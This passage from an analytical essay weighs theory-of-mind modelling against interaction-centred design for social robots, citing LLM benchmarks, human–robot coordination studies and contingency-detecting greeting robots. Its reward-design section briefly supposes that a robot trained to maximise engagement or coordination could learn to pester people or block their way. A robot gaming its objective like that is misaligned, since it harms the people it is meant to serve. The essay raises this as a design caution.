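*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a similar split in stories about people. Llama-3.1-8B recognised a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, where guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. Reminding the model of the mental state raised the figure to 63.2%, so the model sometimes failed because it didn't use information it could supply when asked. The three models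 in the study were small, and the gap varied widely between tests.

Larger models also have trouble when they have to act. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put teams of simulated agents in a house, gave each agent private information and limited their messages. One agent might put a bowl on a table, and a second agent might have to confirm that the bowl is there, which it can do only after seeing the bowl or being told about it. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information.

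On the hardest tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, though on average they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what their partners knew. The researchers had built these tasks largely from examples that leading models had failed, which partly explains the low scores. On the standard tasks, one of Google's Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions, completing 42.5% of its attempts and answering 27.5% of the questions correctly. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

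Juneja and colleagues traced 93% of the failures they sampled to coordination problems, such as an agent withholding something its partner needed. *ToMAS* (2026) advises caution about such diagnoses, since agents can also fail because of a badly designed protocol or trouble with their tools.

Performance can vary widely between models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports tests in which models had to plan and act to bring about beliefs in others. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now old, and newer ones may not share their weaknesses.

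Jung can fairly use these results to argue that a robot should learn and be tested as a participant, since one that scores well as an observer may still do poorly when it takes part. But the results don't show that a robot can ignore what its partner knows, because the agents in the simulated house often failed when they ignored it.

### Building with a hidden goal

The most direct comparison comes from *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026). A person and a robot arm took turns building a structure from nine coloured pieces and could talk to each other. Each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither picture was enough to determine the whole structure.

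The robot estimated the person's picture by inverse planning, using a language model instead of the noisily rational formula. It started with four candidate pictures, all equally likely. For each one, the model suggested what someone with that picture would probably do, then compared its suggestions with what the person had done. Other parts of the system chose a subgoal and a move, and an ordinary program rejected physically impossible moves.

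Five graduate students worked with this robot and two others. One of those two robots had the same system without the explicit estimate of the person's picture. The other used a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.

| Robot | Average steps | Participants who finished | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal estimate | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal estimate | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
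| Reinforcement-learning policy | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Average trust before the experiment was 68.6. The explicit estimate seems to have helped a little, and the robot's confidence in the right picture rose as people built. But this was a pilot study with five participants, so a difference of 1.2 steps or 3.8 points of trust could easily be due to chance.

The second row does not establish Jung's view, even though everybody finished with a robot that kept no written estimate of their goal. Mangalindan and colleagues removed only that estimate. The language model still received the history of moves and whatever the person had told it, and it could have inferred the goal from those while planning. The experiment therefore compares explicit inference with inference that may have been hidden, and cannot show how well a robot would do without any inference.

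Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, tried to detect hidden partner models from the outside. People and language-model agents played a colour-matching game, and other language models searched the records for behaviours such as perspective-taking, which they found regularly. But an agent that writes "you have the axe, so you should cut the tree" may be tracking its partner or repeating a common way of talking about teamwork. We could distinguish the two only with a test inside the model, like the one with Carla's coffee.

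The reinforcement-learning policy's poor results with people don't necessarily show that robots need to model their partners. Four people gave up on it in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its average of 10.2 steps mostly reflects abandoned attempts. In simulation, two such policies that had trained together finished every time, in five steps on average. When one worked with a language model instead, the pair failed all ten attempts. The policy had learned to coordinate with one familiar partner, as Fernando and colleagues' agents did on their invisible line. Training with a wider range of partners might have helped it as much as an explicit model of their goals.

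## What would a robot built for interaction do differently?

The reinforcement-learning robot that four of its five partners gave up on had learned to coordinate only with its training partner. Jung also wants robots to learn policies for coordination, but ones that cover entering an interaction, keeping it going and repairing it when it goes wrong. This would change how a robot works in three ways.

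| Proposed shift | Robot that models minds | Robot built for interaction |
|---|---|---|
| From internal states to what the situation calls for | Computes that it is "pleased" and waves to show it | Waves because somebody has just waved at it |
| From detached inference to participation | Watches until it has classified the person's intention, then acts | Makes a small move early and adjusts it as the person reacts |
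| From fixed meaning to meaning potential | Counts its wave as a greeting once its arm has moved | Waits to see whether the person treats the wave as a greeting |

Predicting a plausible next action, as GPT-4 did when it planned a robot's nod, would cover only the first shift. A robot can choose a suitable gesture and then ignore what happens next, so Jung also suggests training robots for responsiveness, repair and contingency detection (working out whether a person's behaviour depends on the robot's own).

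A robot that treats its wave as having only potential meaning must be able to react when people don't respond "as intended", in Jung's words. So it needs some record of what it was trying to do, even if the wave isn't yet a greeting.

### Actions that reveal information

The idea of acting to find something out comes from Kirsh and Maglio's (1994) study of people playing the video game Tetris, *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*. Players turn and shift falling shapes to fit them into rows. A pragmatic action brings a shape closer to where it should land. An epistemic action makes the player's thinking easier, faster or more reliable. For example, a player may move a shape to the left and then back again. This doesn't change where the shape will land, but the player may have learned something worth more than the lost time.

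A planner that tracks only where the shapes are would treat this as a wasted move, so Kirsh and Maglio propose that planners also track what the player knows. Their everyday examples include scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite.

Jung applies the distinction to robots and concludes that everything a robot does is also a probe and a hypothesis. When a robot raises its arm to a passer-by, the hypothesis is that they are greeting each other, and her response is evidence for or against it.

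This stretches Kirsh and Maglio's idea. They call an action epistemic only if its main function is to improve the agent's own thinking, whereas Jung treats every action as both epistemic and pragmatic. A Tetris shape also stays the same while the player learns about it, but a passer-by may become willing to stop because the robot waved. The Tetris research is a good reason to design robots that act to find things out, but it does not support the claim that an action's meaning is unsettled until someone responds.

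### A greeting that can be taken back

Suppose a robot in the lobby of an office building greets visitors and offers directions. A woman comes in. The robot senses how far away she is, how fast she is walking, which way her head and body are facing, and any sound she makes. It raises its arm halfway and watches for a change in her behaviour over the next 2.4 seconds. It then has three possible moves:

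- **Continue.** If she waves, nods or speaks to it, the robot finishes the wave and says hello.
- **Rephrase.** If she seems not to have noticed, or stops and looks puzzled, the robot lowers its arm and says, "Hello, do you need directions?" It does this only once.
- **Withdraw.** If she turns away, says "not now" or sees the arm and walks on, the robot lowers it and keeps out of her way.

The time limit comes from *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, in which Movellan recorded how long four people took to answer an animated character and settled on a range of 0.8 to 2.4 seconds. At a normal walking pace, the woman covers about three metres in 2.4 seconds, so the robot has to start while she is still some way off.

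A robot that classified her intent once would study her as she came in, decide whether she was open to a greeting, and then give the full greeting or stay still. Suppose 30% of people who come in as she did are open to one. The robot gains a point for each of them it greets and loses a quarter of a point for each other person it greets. If it can't tell the two groups apart by watching, it has to greet everyone or no one. For every 100 people, greeting everyone scores 30 − 17.5 = 12.5 points.

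Now suppose that 60% of the people who are open to a greeting respond to the half-raised arm, and that the sensors wrongly report a response from 5% of the others. The robot that probes gives the full greeting to 18 people who welcome it and about 4 who don't, and scores about 17. It misses 12 people who would have liked a greeting, but it also avoids greeting about 66 who wouldn't.

This assumes that nobody minds the half-raised arm. If uninterested people minded it a quarter as much as a full greeting, the two robots would score about the same. A robot that could recognise interested people from their walk would not need to probe.

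With the same numbers, a second attempt is worthwhile if the chance that she is open to a greeting is above 0.2, assuming that the attempt reaches her.

| What happened after the arm went up | Chance she is open to a greeting | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| She responded | 0.84 | Continue |
| She was facing the robot and did not respond | 0.15 | Withdraw |
| She was looking at her phone and did not respond | 0.29 | Rephrase |

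If only 10% of interested people would notice the arm while looking at a phone, as in the last row, the robot learns little from her silence.

Better measures of the robot's success would be how many people who wanted a greeting got one, how many others it bothered, how quickly it backed off, and how often it and the person recovered from a misunderstanding. Counting returned waves would be a poor measure, because a robot could get more of them by pestering people. To find out who wanted a greeting and who was bothered, the researchers would have to ask people afterwards, including those who walked past. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (Davis, 2026) similarly argues for judging AI systems by how an exchange develops over time as well as by their outputs.

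### What roboticists have built

Movellan built a robot that detects whether anyone is responding to it. It has a small loudspeaker and one sensor, which registers only whether there is sound. The robot estimates how often it hears sound when a person would be likely to answer, and how often at other times. If the rates differ, someone is probably responding. The robot times its own sounds to learn as much as possible about whether someone is responding.

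The robot takes turns without being programmed to, because it can learn from a reply only if it waits for one. In a simulation, it made a sound about every 5.9 seconds. It started with a 1% probability that somebody responsive was present and passed 50% by the fourth reply, after about 30 seconds. A ten-month-old baby whom Movellan had filmed with a responsive robot made sounds at almost the same intervals. Movellan says the real robot worked "remarkably well" but reports no measurements of its performance.

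The baby took part in a 1986 experiment by Movellan and the psychologist John Watson, which resembled the comparison between live and replayed greetings. Some babies faced a robot that responded to them, while others faced one that produced the same lights, sounds and turns on a schedule taken from another baby's session. The babies with the responsive robot made five times as many sounds. This is evidence that babies treat a robot differently when it responds to them, even if its lights, sounds and turns are the same.

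Chu, Bullard and Thomaz (2014), in *Multimodal Real-Time Contingency Detection for HRI*, built a greeting robot much like the one in the lobby. It said "Hi", compared the person's sound and movement in the two seconds before the greeting with the three seconds after it, then either carried on talking or said "Bye". Seven people each responded to it in half of their trials and ignored it in the rest. The robot correctly judged whether the person had responded 67% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

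The researchers had also planned for the robot to wave, but the wave was too slow. People responded before it ended and couldn't understand why the robot didn't react. The lobby robot would have the same problem if it couldn't watch and move at the same time.

Chu and colleagues also removed some training examples of people supposedly ignoring the robot, because those people had responded subtly, for example by looking at it, saying "hold on" and looking away. A contingency detector can register that such a person heard the robot, but the robot also has to recognize that she does not want to talk yet.

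Short, Chang and Thomaz (2018), in *Detecting Contingency for HRI in Open-World Environments*, tested a faster method in the entrance area of a university building. Their robot makes a short probe and measures how much sound and movement change afterwards. It counts the change as a response only if it is large compared with changes in the previous few minutes. This comparison helps when a class ends and the hall fills with people. The method was 89.5% accurate on acted examples in the laboratory and 81% accurate on natural behaviour in the building.

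The 81% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tested on equal numbers of responses and non-responses, while people in the building reacted to only 14 of 130 probes. The best version detected 82% of the reactions and raised a false alarm in 12% of the other cases. At those rates, 130 probes would produce about 11 correct detections and 14 false alarms.

Short and colleagues then had the robot ask passers-by to fill in a survey. When it asked only after detecting a response, 4 of its 13 requests led to a completed survey (31%). When it asked at regular intervals, 10 of 38 did (26%). With one fewer completed survey, the first condition would have had the lower rate. The study shows that the robot can interrupt people much less often, but not that it chose better moments to ask.

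Delay is another problem. Rudaz, Tatarian and colleagues (2022) note that robots often take several seconds to become active after somebody arrives, and argue that this wait affects what kind of thing people take the robot to be. In *Pre-beginnings in Human-Robot Encounters*, Scheffler and Pitsch (2020) had a hidden operator deal with such delays in a robot museum guide. The operator decided when to continue based on the direction of the visitor's head, a cue that a robot could also use.

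Robots have made less progress with repair. Kopp and Krämer (2021), in *Revisiting Human-Agent Communication*, cite research on 12 languages which found that people repaired a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. People tended to ask the most specific question they could, such as "Did you say Tuesday?" rather than "Huh?", which leaves the other person less to do. Kopp and Krämer found that artificial systems had only small parts of this ability.

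The wheelchair that accepted a user's correction about a drawer has one of those parts. Other researchers are working on how robots can notice trouble. *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024* (Pramanick and Rossi, 2024) describes an entry in a competition to detect "interaction ruptures" from several kinds of signal. A robot that detects a rupture still has to find out what went wrong.

### Participation as a benchmark

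In *Making Sense with Social Robots*, Fantasia, Brinck and Balkenius propose participatory sense-making as a benchmark for robots. They build on work by Peter Kahn and colleagues, who listed nine benchmarks, including reciprocity and privacy, and later described eight recurring patterns in how children interact with a robot, such as recovering from mistakes. Fantasia and colleagues think these lists leave out how people negotiate what is going on between them, for instance when a group at a restaurant moves from greeting one another to deciding who sits where.

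Fantasia and colleagues concede that building robots for interaction would be "a daunting task". People combine speech, gaze and movement on several time scales at once and adapt to changes in context. Roboticists have not built a robot that can do the same, and popular robots like Nao and Pepper can't be programmed to do it. Fantasia and colleagues also leave open which human abilities are basic enough to start with and how a robot should learn them. As an early step, they cite a robot by Satake and colleagues that approached people in a shopping mall and turned its body in response to their reactions. It made contact more successfully than robots that used simpler methods.

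Their main example shows how hard it is to leave mentalizing out. A robot is helping an elderly woman across a busy road as a car approaches. It leans forward to judge the car's speed and to find out whether the driver has seen them and intends to stop. The outcome depends on what all three do, but the robot is still mentalizing when it tries to infer what the driver has seen and intends.

Kahn wanted benchmarks that researchers could turn into testable claims, and participatory sense-making isn't yet one of those either. One option is to measure whether the person or the robot does the adjusting. The delivery robot that the window cleaner made room for would score badly. Fantasia and colleagues want designers to treat people and robots as participants "of equal standing", whereas Frijns (2023) proposes an asymmetric model that highlights the differences between them.

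### What should the robot get rewarded for?

A robot that learns a policy needs a numerical objective, and Jung does not provide one. Using "sustaining coordination" literally as the objective would be dangerous, because a robot rewarded for every second of coordination could learn to keep stepping into people's way, like the two strangers stuck in the corridor.

Some researchers have proposed similar objectives. *Are you still with me?* (2020) describes a way to measure engagement and suggests feeding the result to a learning system so that the robot can maximise engagement.

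Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, show what such a measure can miss. In a mock hospital storeroom, 32 people collected items for a patient with a robot's help. One version of the robot followed them closely, kept offering help and asked them to look at it when they talked. The other kept its distance and offered help when they turned to it or reached a difficult part of the task.

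| Average rating | Persistent robot | Selective robot |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3.64 | 3.57 |
| Intrusiveness (out of 5) | 2.88 | 1.91 |
| People who preferred it | 14 | 15 |

People found the persistent robot much more intrusive but about equally engaging. Training a robot on engagement scores alone would therefore not favour selective behaviour. Neither robot learned its behaviour in this study, so the risk remains a prediction.

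Jung can reply that interaction is supposed to help people make sense of a situation and is not an end in itself. The lobby robot's score reflects this by deducting points for unwanted greetings. Without this penalty, the robot would always try again.

Setting the penalty for interruptions is difficult, however, because people differ. Three of the 32 participants had no preference and the rest split almost evenly, with some finding the persistent robot good company in an unfamiliar place. To suit a particular person, the robot has to learn how much she minds interruptions, either by asking her or by observing her reactions. Both methods involve estimating what she wants, and Jung hoped to make such estimates less central.

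### Is this already a decision process under uncertainty?

The lobby robot tracks the probability of something it cannot see and acts partly to learn more about it, as the cars that probed drivers did. Treating an action as a probe is not new to robotics, since engineers have a standard method for such problems, called a partially observable Markov decision process. Kopp and Krämer note that designers of spoken dialogue systems have used the method too.

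A designer can use this method without committing to mentalizing, though. For Movellan's robot, the hidden fact is whether anything nearby responds to it, which is not a belief or a desire. Movellan describes the approach as "reactive, not cognitive" and compares it to a dance. *A barebones communicative robot based on social contingency and Infomax Control* extends the method to a robot that also updates its model of the person. A designer can therefore use a decision process to follow Jung's advice about probing and leave open whether the hidden fact is a mental state.

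The method can also allow for a person who changes during the encounter, for example by including a chance that the wave makes her more willing to talk. But the robot, like the one in the kitchen, can consider only the explanations on its list. Suppose the woman takes the half-raised arm as a signal to stop, and waits at the door. If the list contains only "open to a greeting" and "not open", the robot will count her stopping as a response and finish its wave. The designer could add "thinks I told her to stop", but can't list every misunderstanding in advance.

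Jung wants models that "continuously update what the interaction turns out to be about". Such a model would solve this problem if researchers could build one. A language model might generate new interpretations during the encounter, which the robot could test by asking. This would still be a decision process, but the list of possible interpretations would grow.

### Combining interaction with models of minds

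Kopp and Krämer argue that conversation needs both mentalizing and joint co-construction, in which people build an understanding step by step by testing and correcting their ideas of what the other means. They divide this work into three layers, which also apply to the greeting in the lobby.

| Layer | What each side needs to know | In the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Are we paying attention to each other? | Has she noticed the robot? |
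| Understanding | Did the message get across? | Did she take the raised arm as a greeting? |
| Plans and goals | Do we want compatible things? | Does she want directions, or just to get past? |

A robot can manage much of its contact with a person by reacting quickly to gaze and sound. For understanding, Kopp and Krämer think it must estimate at least three things: what it has understood of the person's words, what the person has understood of its own, and what both believe they share. Because inverse planning can become intractable, they want the robot to use rough estimates and reason more deeply only when something goes wrong.

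They describe one agent that already does a little of this. While speaking, it watches the listener's feedback, estimates how well the listener is following, and gives more detail if the listener seems to be having trouble. This improved the balance between the time it spent and how well it got its message across. A simple rule might have worked as well, as with the woman who frowned at the robot's explanation. In *Towards a Model of the Interplay of Mentalizing and Mirroring*, Kahl and Kopp work towards a fuller model that connects beliefs about others with predictions of their actions.

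Kopp and Krämer wrote in 2021 that no system could hold a half-decent conversation. Language models now can, but a robot that can write a good reply may still fail to stop talking at the right time. Kopp and Krämer also say that researchers have not yet established whether agents with both abilities communicate better. Wallis (2021), in *Mind Reading at Work*, agrees with their account of the problem but not with their solution. He thinks machines can cooperate by responding to the situation, without mentalizing or common ground.

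To accept the combined position, Jung would have to let robots routinely estimate what people want and what they have noticed and understood. Jung would also have to drop the strong claim about meaning, because Kopp and Krämer's speaker compares the listener's interpretation with what she meant to say, and so must have meant something beforehand. This may be a smaller concession than it seems, since Jung never set out to dismiss theory of mind.

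Defenders of theory of mind would have to give up the sufficiency assumption and the hope that a robot can work out what somebody means before it acts. They would also have to accept that a robot can often manage with a crude model of a person, or none, as long as it notices when things go wrong. The robot doesn't need to predict the woman's mistake if it can respond when she stops at the door. To do that, it has to recognize that people who return a greeting don't usually stand still and wait, and then consider what she might have thought the arm meant, or ask her.
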